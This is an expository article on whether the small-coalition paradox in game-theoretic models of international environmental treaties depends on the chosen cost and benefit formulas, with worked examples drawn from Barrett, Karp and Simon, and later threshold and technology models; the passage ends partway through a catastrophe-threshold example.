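# Does the small-coalition paradox depend on the formulas used for costs and benefits?

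## The participation game and the role of functional forms

The small-coalition paradox is a prediction about international treaties that economists drew from game theory in the early 1990s. It concerns problems such as climate change, which many states share and no higher authority can force them to solve. In the standard models, only two or three states join a treaty that requires anything of its members. Some versions allow a large membership, but only when cooperation would bring little benefit. Economists nearly always derived these results using specific formulas for the costs and benefits of contributing, because the general problem is hard to solve. Karp and Simon (2013), in *Participation games and international environmental agreements*, showed that other cost curves, equally acceptable in economic theory, allow stable coalitions of any size. It is therefore unclear how much of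 the paradox results from the choice of formulas.

### Treaties without an enforcer

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in the official British text from the FCDO (1980), provides that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, and that a treaty obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force is void. States that do sign must perform the treaty in good faith, but many treaties have an exit clause. The United States used one in February 2026, when it gave notice that it would leave the UN climate convention. Its exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2026). The International Court of Justice can hear an injured state's case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

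Scott Barrett is the economist whose models made the paradox well known. His 1999 article *International Cooperation and the International Commons* separates two senses in which participation is voluntary. No state has to sign, and nobody can reliably make a signatory comply. An agreement that works under these conditions has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving, after accounting for how the others would respond.

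The models behind the paradox deal only with the first sense, because they assume that a state that joins does what the coalition decides. The survey chapter *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) treats compliance as a separate and possibly harder problem, since a state that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice the cheating.

### From cartels to treaties

The participation game comes from the study of price-fixing. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) describes an industry where some firms form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without holding back output, so they always earn more than the members. Every firm therefore seems to have reason to want a cartel but to stay out of it.

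That reasoning leaves out the effect of a firm leaving the cartel. Its departure lowers the price, and it then has to sell at that lower price like everyone else. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that with a finite number of identical firms, at least one cartel size is always stable. In their example, with quadratic costs and a straight demand curve, the stable cartel had exactly three members in any industry of four or more firms. When they introduced the game, they said they did not know whether the cartel's share of a growing industry shrinks towards zero under more general cost and demand curves.

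Environmental economists adopted the game within a decade. In *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco found that stable coalitions exist but only a few countries choose to cooperate. Barrett (1994) reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*.

The treaty version has two stages. In the first, each of N states decides whether to join. In the second, every state makes a contribution q, such as a cut in emissions or restraint in developing AI. The contributions sum to Q. Every state, member or not, receives the benefit B(Q) and bears the cost C(q) of its own contribution. The coalition chooses its members' contributions to maximise their joint payoff, while each outsider maximises only its own. States look ahead to the second stage when they decide whether to join.

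A coalition is stable if it passes two tests. It is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. In the working paper behind their article, Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, fold both tests into one quantity, the joiner's gain. This is the change in a state's payoff when it becomes the nth member instead of staying outside a coalition of n − 1:

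g(n) = [B(Qₙ) − C(sₙ)] − [B(Qₙ₋₁) − C(fₙ₋₁)]

Here Qₙ is the total contribution when the coalition has n members, sₙ is what each member then contributes, and fₙ is what each outsider contributes. The first bracket is a state's payoff inside the coalition and the second is its payoff outside. By convention an indifferent state joins, so a coalition of n is stable when g(n) is zero or more and g(n + 1) is negative. If all N states are members, only the first condition applies because no state is left to join.

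### Three states, worked by hand

Suppose three identical states each get one unit of benefit for every unit anyone contributes, so a total contribution of Q gives each state a benefit of B(Q) = Q. Contributing q costs a state q²/2. The marginal cost, or the cost of one further unit, is then q, which starts at zero and rises steadily as the state contributes more.

A state acting alone gains 1 from each unit it contributes, so it contributes until its marginal cost reaches 1. Two states acting jointly count the benefit to both, so each unit is worth 2 to them and each state contributes 2. Three states acting jointly contribute 3 each.

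| States in the coalition | Each member contributes | Each outsider contributes | Total | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 3 | – | 2.5 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Three | 3 | – | 9 | 4.5 | – |

Starting from no agreement, two states that team up each go from 2.5 to 3, so g(2) is 0.5. The third state is now in a comfortable position. It gets 4.5 as an outsider while the members get 3. If it joins it also gets 4.5, so g(3) is exactly zero and only the tie rule brings it in. (Harstad, who does not break ties this way, counts both two and three as stable sizes in a model of the same kind.)

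The third state triples its own contribution by joining, yet it doesn't lose. If it left, it would save 4 in costs, but total contribution would fall from 9 to 5. Half of that fall would be its own reduction. The other half would come from the two remaining members, who would each cut back from 3 to 2 because they would no longer count the leaver's benefit. This cutback is the only punishment in the game. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, points out in a chapter on such agreements that the threat is credible because the remaining members would only be doing what was then best for them.

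Add a fourth state and the punishment is too weak. Outside a coalition of three, the fourth state gets 9.5: a total of 10, less its own cost of 0.5. Inside, all four contribute 4, the total is 16, each pays 8, and the payoff is 8. Joining would cost it 1.5. For these formulas the joiner's gain works out in general as

g(n) = (n − 1)(3 − n)/2

which is negative for every n above three. N has dropped out, so the coalition stays at three whether the world has four states or two hundred.

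The share of the possible gains that the three achieve depends on N. With three states in the world, they capture everything. With ten, total payoff is 95 if each acts alone and 500 if all cooperate, a possible gain of 405. The stable coalition of three raises the total from 95 to 143, a gain of 48, or about 12 percent of what full cooperation would add.

### Who moves first, and what stays fixed

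In the simultaneous version of the game, which economists call Cournot or Nash, the coalition and the outsiders choose their contributions at the same time. Each side takes the other's contributions as given.

In the leadership, or Stackelberg, version, the coalition chooses first, taking into account how the outsiders will respond.

In the three-state example, the order of moves makes no difference, because an outsider contributes 1 whatever the others do. The order matters when each further unit brings less benefit, because outsiders then contribute less as the coalition contributes more. Economists had long believed, based mostly on specific formulas and simulations, that stable coalitions are larger when the coalition moves first. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024), in *The Stackelberg vs. Nash-Cournot Folk-theorem in International Environmental Agreements*, proved this for a generic payoff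 function.

The models at issue share four simplifying assumptions. All states are identical, so the theory predicts how many states join but not which ones. Only one coalition can form. Membership is open, so the members cannot turn a state away. Each state decides once whether to join, taking the other states' decisions as fixed.

These assumptions all matter. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which farsighted states expect that one departure may set off others. A state that fears this has more reason to stay, and Harstad lists this among the ways a coalition can be larger. Relaxing the assumptions and changing the formulas can both change the answer, so a fair test of the formulas has to keep the rest of the game fixed.

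### Convex cost and convex marginal cost

Economic theory limits the choice of formulas. Economists usually require C(q) to be convex, which means that marginal cost never falls, so each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. This is easy to defend, since a sensible government takes the cheap measures first.

Marginal cost rises when the cost function is convex, but it can rise at an increasing rate, which makes marginal cost itself convex, or at a decreasing rate, which makes it concave. All three cost functions below are convex, and any of them would be acceptable in a textbook.

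| Cost function | Marginal cost at q = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Shape of marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| q³/3 | 1, 4, 9, 16 | convex |
| q²/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | straight line |
| ⅔q^1.5 | 1, 1.4, 1.7, 2 | concave |

Convex marginal cost is therefore an extra assumption, easy to miss because it sounds like the standard one. Karp and Simon report that every cost function in the treaty literature before their paper had convex marginal cost, counting linear marginal cost as the borderline case.

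The three-state example shows why the shape could matter. With B(Q) = Q, each member of a coalition of n contributes until its marginal cost equals n. A newcomer raises that level to n + 1, and the slope of the marginal cost curve determines how much more each member contributes. When a fourth member joins, each existing member's contribution rises from 9 units to 16 on the concave curve in the table, but only from about 1.7 to 2 on the convex one. A bigger response from the others makes joining more attractive, but the newcomer also has to match their higher contribution at its own expense. Which effect is larger depends on the whole curve, and Karp and Simon worked out which curves favour large coalitions.

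### Two claims in one paradox

In *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters*, Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021) use "the paradox of cooperation" to mean that either stable coalitions are small, or they are large and the potential gains from cooperation are small. This combines two claims that need separate names. The small-size result is that a stable coalition has only two or three members, however many states there are. The inverse link is that stable coalitions are large only when the gains from cooperation are small.

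The small size of coalitions and the link between their size and the gains from cooperation come from different formulas. In the worked example, suppose the cost of contributing falls to a tenth, so that it is q²/20. Every contribution, every payoff and the gains from cooperation rise tenfold, but the coalition stays at three. The coalition is small here, but its size has no connection to the gains. Other formulas of Barrett's give the opposite result, in which nearly every state may join, but only once the cost of contributing cancels nearly all of the benefit.

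"Small gains" must also be small relative to something, such as the total benefit at stake. Doubling both B and C doubles the gains from cooperation without changing anyone's decision, so an inverse link between coalition size and absolute gains would be trivially false.

The small-size result and the inverse link between coalition size and gains from cooperation are each artifacts if they fail under other formulas that theory allows, namely those in which benefits rise with total contribution and costs are convex. One allowed pair of benefit and cost curves with a stable coalition of forty states out of a hundred is enough to refute the small-size result as a general claim. If the gains from cooperation in that case were tiny, though, the inverse link would still hold. Refuting the inverse link requires an allowed pair of curves that gives a stable coalition with both many members and large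 gains, which would also refute the small-size result.

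## 1992 to 2003: the formulas that gave small coalitions

In a 1992 draft of his article on self-enforcing agreements, Barrett tried four pairs of benefit and cost formulas, and FAO printed the results in its chapter. One pair gives a coalition of three, another gives two, and a third gives none. With the fourth, the coalition can have anywhere from zero to N members, depending on the parameters. Economists could therefore see almost from the start that the formulas mattered. But FAO concluded from all four that when many states share a problem, a treaty can do little to improve on what they would do without one.

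### Linear benefits and quadratic costs

The three-state example used a benefit of B(Q) = Q and a cost of q²/2. If the cost is instead q²/(2M), a larger M means a lower cost. An outsider then contributes M, and each member of a coalition of n contributes nM.

When a state joins as the nth member, total contribution rises by 2(n − 1)M, half of it from the newcomer and half from the existing members. The newcomer's cost goes up from M/2 to n²M/2. Its gain from joining is therefore

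g(n) = 2(n − 1)M − (n² − 1)M/2 = M(n − 1)(3 − n)/2

The benefit of joining grows linearly with the coalition's size, n, while the cost grows with the square of n, and they are equal at n = 3. M multiplies the whole expression, so changing it cannot turn a gain into a loss, and the coalition stays at three members at any level of cost.

The share of gains achieved doesn't depend on M either. A coalition of three adds 6M(N − 2) to the total payoff, and full cooperation would add MN(N − 1)²/2. Dividing one by the other gives a formula that Karp and Simon also report:

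share of gains achieved = 12(N − 2) / (N(N − 1)²)

| Number of states | Share of gains achieved by the stable coalition |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.12% |

The share falls this fast because the gain the coalition achieves grows only in proportion to N, the number of states that benefit, while the possible gain grows roughly with the cube of N. As N rises, more states would contribute, each would contribute more, and each contribution would benefit more states.

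FAO works through an example with ten states, a much larger benefit and a different cost. Total payoff is 38,000 if each state acts alone, 57,200 with the stable coalition of three and 200,000 if all cooperate. The coalition again achieves 12 percent of the possible gain. FAO also notes that when contributing has a high cost and brings little benefit, states would do little even under full cooperation, so they lose little by not cooperating. That is true here, but it doesn't change how many states join.

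### A marginal cost curve that bends upwards

The third member of that coalition is exactly indifferent about joining, so a small change in the cost curve can push it out. Barrett's 1994 article includes an example, a cost curve that researchers had already used to estimate the cost of cutting greenhouse gases. The curve's marginal cost is convex and, as Karp and Simon note, the stable coalition has two members (Proposition 4 of the article).

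FAO's list of results from the 1992 draft includes a logarithmic cost formula that gives the same answer and is very probably the same curve. Its marginal cost is proportional to −ln(1 − q/a), where a is the most a state could contribute. The marginal cost is close to zero for the first cuts and rises without limit as q approaches a.

Suppose q is the percentage by which a state cuts its emissions, and each percentage point that any state cuts is worth one unit to every state. Let marginal cost be −10 ln(1 − q/100). A state acting alone then cuts 9.5 percent. Two acting jointly cut 18.1 percent each, and three cut 25.9 percent each. The second member gains 4.4 units by joining. If a third joined, total cuts would rise by 32.0 points, worth 32.0 units to it, but its own costs would rise by 32.3 units. It would lose 0.3 units by joining, so it stays out.

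The third state loses by joining because each existing member would cut only 7.8 points more in response, compared with 8.6 points when the second member joined. The response is smaller because further cuts have become harder. If the marginal cost curve were a straight line, the two responses would be equal and the third state would break even. The coalition stays at two however steep this logarithmic curve is, so here too its size does not depend on the gains from cooperation.

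This cost curve is the most realistic of the early group, since researchers had used it in earlier cost estimates. It is also the most pessimistic one that still allows a coalition. The small-size result may have looked more reliable than it was because the coalition shrank when a more realistic formula replaced a convenient one.

### Constant marginal cost up to a limit

A different cost formula, which Karp and Simon take from Barrett's 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*, removes the small-size result. Each state can contribute at most one unit, at a cost of c per unit. Benefits are still B(Q) = Q, and c is greater than 1, so no state contributes anything on its own.

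A coalition of n counts each unit as worth n to its members. It contributes nothing if n is less than c, and everything it can if n is c or more. The gain from joining depends on where the newcomer stands in relation to this tipping point:

- If the coalition is still smaller than c with the newcomer in it, nobody contributes and joining changes nothing.
- If the newcomer brings the coalition up to c or just past it, contributions jump from zero to n, and its gain is n − c.
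- If the others would contribute anyway, the newcomer adds one unit, which is worth 1 to it and costs c, so it loses c − 1.

The stable size is therefore c rounded up to a whole number. At that size, the whole effort would stop if any member left, so all of them stay. Another state has no reason to join, because it would take on costs for benefits it already gets.

With ten states, full cooperation is worth 10(10 − c), and a coalition of n achieves n/10 of it.

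| Cost per unit, c | Members | Gains from cooperation | Share of gains achieved | Amount achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 75 | 30% | 22.5 |
| 4.9 | 5 | 51 | 50% | 25.5 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 15 | 90% | 13.5 |

This is the plainest example of the inverse link. If full cooperation would bring 100 units of benefit, nine of ten states join when it would cost 85 units, and three join when it would cost 25. The nine achieve nearly all of the gain available to them, but that is less than the three achieve.

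In the middle row, half the states join, and they achieve half of a gain that is only half of the total benefit at stake. Apart from rounding, the percentage of states that join and the percentage of the benefit left after costs always add up to 100. Membership therefore declines steadily as the gains rise, and whether a coalition counts as "large" and its gains as "small" depends on the cutoffs one chooses.

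The members do poorly in every row. A member's payoff is n − c, which is always less than 1, while each outsider gets n. In the last row, the nine members get 0.5 each and the one outsider gets 9.

Cheaper technology can also lower the total payoff in this model. If c is 3.1, four states join and the total payoff is 27.6. If a new technology brings c down to 3, three states are enough to make contributing worthwhile, so the fourth leaves and the total payoff drops to 21. Karp and Simon describe total payoff as a saw-toothed function of cost, because it falls gradually as c rises and then jumps each time c passes a whole number and another member joins. The jumps come from the whole-number arithmetic and from a capacity limit that is the same for every state, so it would be rash to base advice about research spending on them.

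### The same result from repeated play

Barrett had reached the same prediction earlier with an even simpler choice. In Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, a working paper that he revised the following year, each state either cooperates or defects. If z states cooperate, a defector gets bz and a cooperator gets dz − c. When b and d are equal, this is the constant-cost model again, with c/d as the cost per unit of benefit. The stable coalition is the smallest whole number above c/d. (Barrett also allowed d to be larger than b, which means that cooperation pays better for those who cooperate themselves.)

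If b and d are both 3 and c is 4, two states cooperate, no matter how many there are. If b and d are both 1 and c is 149, 150 states cooperate. In a world of exactly 150 states, all of them would join, but full cooperation would yield a net gain of only 150 on a total benefit of 22,500. Barrett concluded that some 200 states can all sustain cooperation only when they have little to gain from it.

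The paper derives this limit from both the participation game and a game that the same states play repeatedly, in which they can punish a defector in later rounds. Game theorists had shown that any number of patient players can sustain cooperation in such repeated games, for instance by threatening never to cooperate again after a single defection. Barrett objected that governments can renegotiate. If one state defected, the rest would soon prefer to call off the punishment and resume cooperating. Because every state would expect this, the threat would not deter defection.

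He therefore required that the punishing states have no common interest in dropping the punishment. While they punish a defector that makes amends by cooperating alone, each of them gets b. If they all went back to cooperating, each would get dN − c. The threat is credible only if b is at least dN − c, so full cooperation is possible only if N is no more than (b + c)/d. When b equals d, this limit is the same as in the participation game.

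The match between the two games bore on a debate among scholars of international law and politics over whether treaties need sanctions. Barrett assumed in the participation game that every member complies, yet membership was just as limited as before. He concluded that the real constraint is how hard it is to deter states from staying out. The match shows that the inverse link doesn't depend on the one-off participation decision. But Barrett used the same straight-line payoffs in both games, so the match gives no evidence about payoffs with other shapes.

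### Barrett's 1994 model

In the formulas so far, each further unit of contribution is worth as much as the one before. The main model of Barrett's 1994 article drops that assumption. Osmani and Tol (2006), in *The Case of two Self-Enforcing International Agreements for Environmental Protection*, set it out with each state's payoff as

b(aQ − Q²/2)/N − cq²/2

For the world as a whole, marginal benefit falls at a constant rate b and reaches zero when total contributions equal a. Each state's marginal cost rises from zero at a constant rate c, so its first unit costs almost nothing. Barrett used the leadership version of the game.

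The results depend almost entirely on the ratio γ = c/b, which measures how steeply costs rise compared with how steeply benefits fall. States contribute a/(1 + γ) in total when acting alone and aN/(N + γ) under full cooperation. With γ = 0.01, ten states contribute 99 percent of a when acting alone and 99.9 percent under full cooperation. With γ = 1, they contribute 50 percent when acting alone and 91 percent under full cooperation.

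FAO reports that the stable coalition in this model can have any size up to N, but that many states join only when the gap between acting alone and full cooperation is very small. The formulas give these results for ten states:

| Ratio γ | Members | Gains from cooperation, as a share of the fully cooperative payoff | Share of gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.008% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.7% | 20% |
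| 0.25 | 4 | 3% | 11% |
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 22% |
| 10 | 2 | 67% | 6% |

This trade-off is harsher than in the constant-cost model, where half the states could join while half the benefit was still available. Here, when six of ten states join, cooperation can add less than 1 percent. The trade-off gets worse with more states. With a hundred states and γ = 0.01, about half join, and the possible gain is less than a hundredth of one percent. Between 2006 and 2022, other economists solved the model exactly and learned more about when its large coalitions occur.

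In Osmani and Tol's example with γ equal to one sixth, five of the ten states join the coalition. The fifth gains 2.6 by joining, and a sixth would lose 2.6. The coalition raises total payoff by about a third of one percent, from 7,255 with no agreement to 7,279. Full cooperation would raise it to 7,377.

Their figures also show that part of the appeal of joining a coalition in this model is the chance to commit to contributing less, which has little to do with the usual reasons for wanting a treaty. With no agreement, each state contributes 8.6. If two form a coalition, they cut their contributions to 3.3 each, because they move first and know that the outsiders will make up part of the shortfall. The outsiders raise theirs to 9.7 each. Total contribution falls, and total payoff falls from 7,255 to 7,210, but the two members are better off than before and better off than the outsiders. Total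 contribution rises above the no-treaty level only when a fifth state joins.

### Cheap and expensive routes to small gains

The constant-cost model and the 1994 model both produce the inverse link, but for opposite reasons. With constant costs, coalitions are large when contributing is so expensive that cooperation is barely worthwhile. In the 1994 model, they are large when contributing is so cheap that states would do nearly all of it without a treaty. A fall in costs therefore shrinks the coalition in the constant-cost model and enlarges it in the 1994 model. Economists cite both models for the same paradox, but the two have contradictory implications for whether better technology would help a treaty.

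Barrett's favourite real case is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nearly every country is a member. Barrett argues that the gains from cooperation were small because a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. This fits the 1994 model with a low γ. It doesn't fit the linear game in the paper where he makes the argument, because that game assumes that no state would ever act alone. The treaty also threatens non-members with trade restrictions, and Barrett credits these threats with much of its membership, so it is weak evidence for any model that leaves them out.

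The last of the four pairs in the 1992 draft combines the falling benefits of the 1994 model with a constant marginal cost and no capacity limit. With this pair, no coalition is stable. As long as outsiders contribute anything, they bring the total up to one fixed level, so each unit a coalition adds reduces their combined contribution by one unit.

Yet the same formulas allow large agreements if the game is repeated. FAO gives examples in which up to 67 states can sustain full cooperation. The limit rises to 88 if the cost per unit falls by about a quarter, but that change also cuts the gains from cooperation by 43 percent. This comparison appears to show the inverse link again, but the same table has another case with a limit of 67 in which the gains are a hundred times larger, because the total benefit at stake is also a hundred times larger.

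### What Barrett said about his formulas

In the 1997 paper, Barrett calls the linear payoffs "obviously special" and says he chose them because they give strong results with very little mathematics. He also says the basic insights hold more generally. His conclusion warns that the predictions are not "context-free", but his example is a treaty backed by trade sanctions, which changes the rules of the game. He doesn't mention there the possibility of a different cost curve under the same rules.

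FAO says that changing the formulas can be "quite crucial" to the results and calls the models "rather special". It gives a general argument for expecting the conclusion to hold anyway. When many states share a problem, each is responsible for only a small part of it. If one state leaves, the others are hurt only a little, so they can credibly punish it only a little.

FAO's argument about weak punishments describes linear benefits with quadratic costs quite well. It fails for the constant-cost model, where one departure from a coalition of 150 ends all contributions, an enormous punishment that does deter countries from leaving. Large coalitions bring small gains in that model because the tipping point is high only when costs are high. The early models therefore reached the same pessimistic conclusion for different reasons, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that other formulas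 would lead there too.

Karp and Simon say the consensus in this period was that stable coalitions are small, except possibly when the potential benefits of cooperation are small too. The standard classroom example, with linear benefits and quadratic costs, supports only the first half of this view. The exception comes from the constant-cost model and the 1994 model, where the small-size result does not hold. No single model could produce both halves of the paradox, because a coalition size fixed at two or three cannot also fall as the gains from cooperation rise.

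| Benefits | Costs | Stable coalition | As the gains from cooperation rise, relative to what is at stake | If contributing gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Quadratic | 3 | Size stays the same | Size stays the same |
| Linear | Logarithmic, with convex marginal cost | 2 | Size stays the same | Size stays the same |
| Linear | Constant marginal cost up to a limit | From 2 to N | Size falls | Size falls |
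| Quadratic, coalition moves first | Quadratic | From 2 to N | Size falls | Size rises |
| Quadratic | Constant marginal cost, no limit | None | No coalition forms | No coalition forms |

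## 1998 to 2013: increasing returns and thresholds

In the models of the 1990s, a state's cost of contributing did not depend on how many other states contributed, and the benefit rose smoothly with total contribution. In some later models, each state that contributes lowers the cost for the others. In others, the benefit jumps once total contribution reaches a certain level. Either change can produce a different kind of game.

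In Barrett's linear game, a prisoners' dilemma, each state does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. In a coordination game, a state wants to cooperate if enough others do and to defect otherwise. Universal cooperation and universal defection are then both Nash equilibria, meaning that no state can gain by changing its choice alone. A treaty still has to move states from the bad equilibrium to the good one, but once there, no state has a reason to leave.

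### Five states with increasing returns

When z states cooperate, Barrett gives each defector a payoff of bz and each cooperator a payoff of dz − c. The cooperator's payoff equals bz − [c − (d − b)z], which is the benefit bz that every state receives minus a cost of cooperating. If d is larger than b, this cost falls by d − b with each additional cooperator, so cooperation has increasing returns.

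A state that sees z others cooperating gets d(z + 1) − c if it joins them and bz if it doesn't. Joining therefore pays once

z ≥ (c − d)/(d − b)

In the 1998 version of his paper, Barrett ruled this case out by assuming that a state always gains by defecting, which keeps the required number above N − 1, the number of other states. Under that assumption, the earlier rule of c/d members, rounded up, still holds. The next example has five states, b = 1 and c = 4, and lets d go higher.

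| d | Others needed before joining pays | Stable coalition | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Gains from cooperation | Share of gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 5, but only 4 exist | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 17.5 | 43% |
| 2.2 | 2 | 5 | 7 | – | 35 | 100% |

(In the first row, the four members are exactly indifferent between cooperating and not, so the tie rule matters. Barrett required a strict gain, which would make it five.)

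When d is 1, the model is the same as the constant-cost model, and the fourth member stays because the other three would stop cooperating without it. When d is 1.5, three states can cooperate profitably by themselves, so the fourth can leave without stopping them and gets 3 instead of 2 by doing so. Even after this moderate rise in d, cooperating still costs a state more than it gets back from its own effort.

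At 2.2, the threat no longer matters, because the fourth state gets 4.8 inside the coalition and 3 outside, and the fifth gets 7 inside and 4 outside. When all five cooperate, the cost to each is 4 − 1.2 × 5, or −2, so cooperating is privately profitable.

Full membership becomes stable when d reaches 1.6. Between 1.6 and 1.75, a coalition of three is also stable, so the same payoffs can support either a small treaty or a complete one. A fourth state would lose by joining alone, although the fourth and fifth would both gain by joining together.

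In the first two rows, membership falls as the gains from cooperation rise from 20 to 47 percent of the total benefit, which fits the inverse link. In the third row, the gains are 64 percent of the benefit and everyone joins. But this doesn't refute the paradox for the standard payoff, B(Q) − C(q), because the cost in the third row depends on how many others cooperate.

### Breakthrough technologies

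In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, Barrett (2006) applied increasing returns to technologies that would eliminate emissions. He considered two agreements, one to pay for the research and one to adopt the result. The research agreement is the easier of the two. If the research costs a fixed sum and states expect to raise exactly that sum, none can gain by paying less, because the technology would then not be developed.

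Getting states to adopt a breakthrough technology is harder. *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change* (Rubio, 2015) reports that, with linear benefits and costs, Barrett again found only the inverse link. The exception was a technology that becomes cheaper to use as more states adopt it.

Narita and Wagner (2017), in *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements*, restate his formula. Suppose there are ten states, and each adoption is worth 1 to every state. Adopting costs a state 5 if it is the only adopter, and 0.5 less for each other state that adopts. This example leaves out the ordinary emission cuts that an adopter no longer makes. A lone adopter loses 4. Once eight others have adopted, the cost falls to 1, which equals a state's benefit from its own adoption, so the last two adopt as well.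 If all ten adopt, each gains 9.5 after costs.

A coalition of four is also stable with these numbers. Its members get 0.5 each, and the rest would stop adopting if one left. A fifth state would get 2 by joining and 4 by staying out. Total payoff is 26 with four adopters and 95 with ten. Increasing returns thus make a complete treaty possible, but states could still get stuck at four.

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. Barrett noted that actual membership usually exceeds this minimum, and suggested that such clauses mostly help states to coordinate. A minimum of eight or more would get the ten states past the point at which membership stalls.

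Narita and Wagner modelled adoption that takes years and includes a cost of switching. They found cases where the outcome depends entirely on expectations, and all states join only if each expects the others to adopt eventually. On this view, a long-term temperature target is useful even though nobody can enforce it, because it gives states a reason to expect others to adopt.

### Cheaper adoption through research

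*Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) describes a model in which a larger coalition forms without increasing returns. The more the states spend on research, the cheaper the technology is to adopt. States first decide whether to join, then how much research to fund, and finally whether to adopt the technology.

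The example has twenty states, and each adoption is again worth 1 to every state. The cost of adopting is 225 divided by total research spending, so if the states spend 225, adoption costs 1 and every state adopts voluntarily. This can happen without a treaty, because if each state pays 11.25 and expects the others to do the same, none can gain by paying less. Each state's net payoff is then 7.75. Under full cooperation, the states would spend only 67 on research and accept a higher cost of adoption, and each would have a net payoff of 13.29.

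Now suppose a coalition forms and pays for the research itself. With fifteen members, each would get about 7.25, less than the 7.75 they would get without a treaty, so they would disband. With sixteen, each gets 8.5. If one left, the coalition would collapse and that member would get only 7.75, so all sixteen stay. The four outsiders get 16 each.

If states don't expect the research to happen without a treaty, the fallback is zero and the stable coalition has only ten members, each with a payoff of 0.51. A better fallback makes the coalition larger, because small coalitions are no longer worth keeping together, but it also leaves less for the treaty to add. The coalition of sixteen raises the average payoff from 7.75 to 10, about 41 percent of the possible gain.

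Rubio instead changed the assumptions about research. In his model, members pool their research and outsiders learn only part of it, so a state that leaves has to spend more on its own. Full membership is stable if climate damage is severe enough to justify the breakthrough and not too much knowledge leaks to outsiders. Membership is complete where cooperation is most needed. This is the reverse of the pattern that, as Rubio notes, William Nordhaus had that year called the "small coalition paradox". The result depends on members keeping some of the benefit to themselves.

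### A few states that bring in the rest

If joining becomes more attractive as others join, a small group may be able to start a chain reaction. In *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, Heal and Kunreuther (2011) define a tipping set as a group whose joining makes it worthwhile for every other state to follow.

In one of their examples, ten states each get 0.5 by staying out, while a state that joins gets 1 for every other state that has joined. Nobody wants to be alone inside, but if any one state joins, all the others will. In a second example the states are numbered, and state i gets 0.91 × i by staying out. If state ten joins, state one gets 1 by joining and 0.91 by staying out, so it joins too. State two then compares 2 with 1.82, and so on up to state nine. (With these numbers, state ten ends up with 9 inside and could get 9.1 outside, so it would need a small payment to stay.)

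For a climate treaty, Heal and Kunreuther require that the cost of joining falls as membership grows, that the cost of staying out doesn't fall, and that staying out eventually costs more than joining. They expect the cost of joining to fall because members can share the cost of developing technology, and because a state's industries have less to fear from foreign competitors once those competitors face the same rules. Their best example is the switch to unleaded petrol. The United States moved first, found a replacement for lead and worked out how to modify engines, so countries that switched later mainly had to adapt their refineries.

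The result depends mostly on the third condition, which is also the hardest to meet. Heal and Kunreuther assume that members and outsiders benefit equally from a cleaner atmosphere, so something else has to make staying out expensive, such as a carbon tariff on imports from non-members, and that adds to the rules of the participation game. They also assume that states would stay in a complete treaty, and then prove that fewer than N − 1 of them can bring it about, though that could still be nearly all of them. The European Union had by then adopted climate policies and urged others to follow, but Heal and Kunreuther concluded that it was at most part of a tipping set.

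Karp and Simon point out that such examples could leave the impression that only special kinds of cost reduction, such as those with increasing returns, encourage states to join.

### A known threshold

Tavoni and İriş (2016), in *Tipping and Reference Points in Climate Change Games*, observe that tipping points occur both in states' decisions and in the climate. For example, an ice sheet may collapse once warming passes some level. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, asks whether fear of such an event could sustain a treaty.

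Suppose every state loses X if total contribution falls below a threshold T, and contributions bring no other benefit. The N states agree to contribute T/N each, just enough to be safe. A state that stops contributing saves its cost, C(T/N), but its departure takes the total below the threshold. It therefore stays if

X ≥ C(T/N)

A state has no reason to leave if the loss it avoids, X, is at least the cost of its share, C(T/N). Averting the catastrophe is worthwhile for all N states together if N × X is at least N × C(T/N). This is the same condition, so no state wants to leave whenever the goal is worth reaching. Failure is also an equilibrium, because one state's share achieves nothing if the others contribute nothing.

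Barrett's full model also keeps the linear benefit. His example has twenty states, with the same benefit, Q, and cost, q²/2, as the three-state example. Without the catastrophe, each state would contribute 1 acting alone and 20 under full cooperation. The threshold is 600, or 30 per state.

A state that drops from 30 to 1 saves 449.5 in costs and gives up 29 in ordinary benefits, so it comes out ahead unless it loses more than 420.5 from the catastrophe. If all twenty states go from 20 to 30, each bears a net cost of 50, so together they should avert the catastrophe whenever X is above 50. When X is between 50 and 420.5, the states are still in a prisoners' dilemma, and Barrett found that no treaty averts the catastrophe in this example. A coalition of three can still form, bringing the total to 26.

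Once X exceeds 420.5, all twenty states join and contribute 600 units in total. Barrett used the leadership version, in which members can make leaving even less attractive. If X is 500 and one state leaves, the other nineteen cut their contributions from 30 units to about 29.9 each. The leaver would rather fill the gap than suffer the catastrophe, so it contributes 32.6 units, more than it did as a member.

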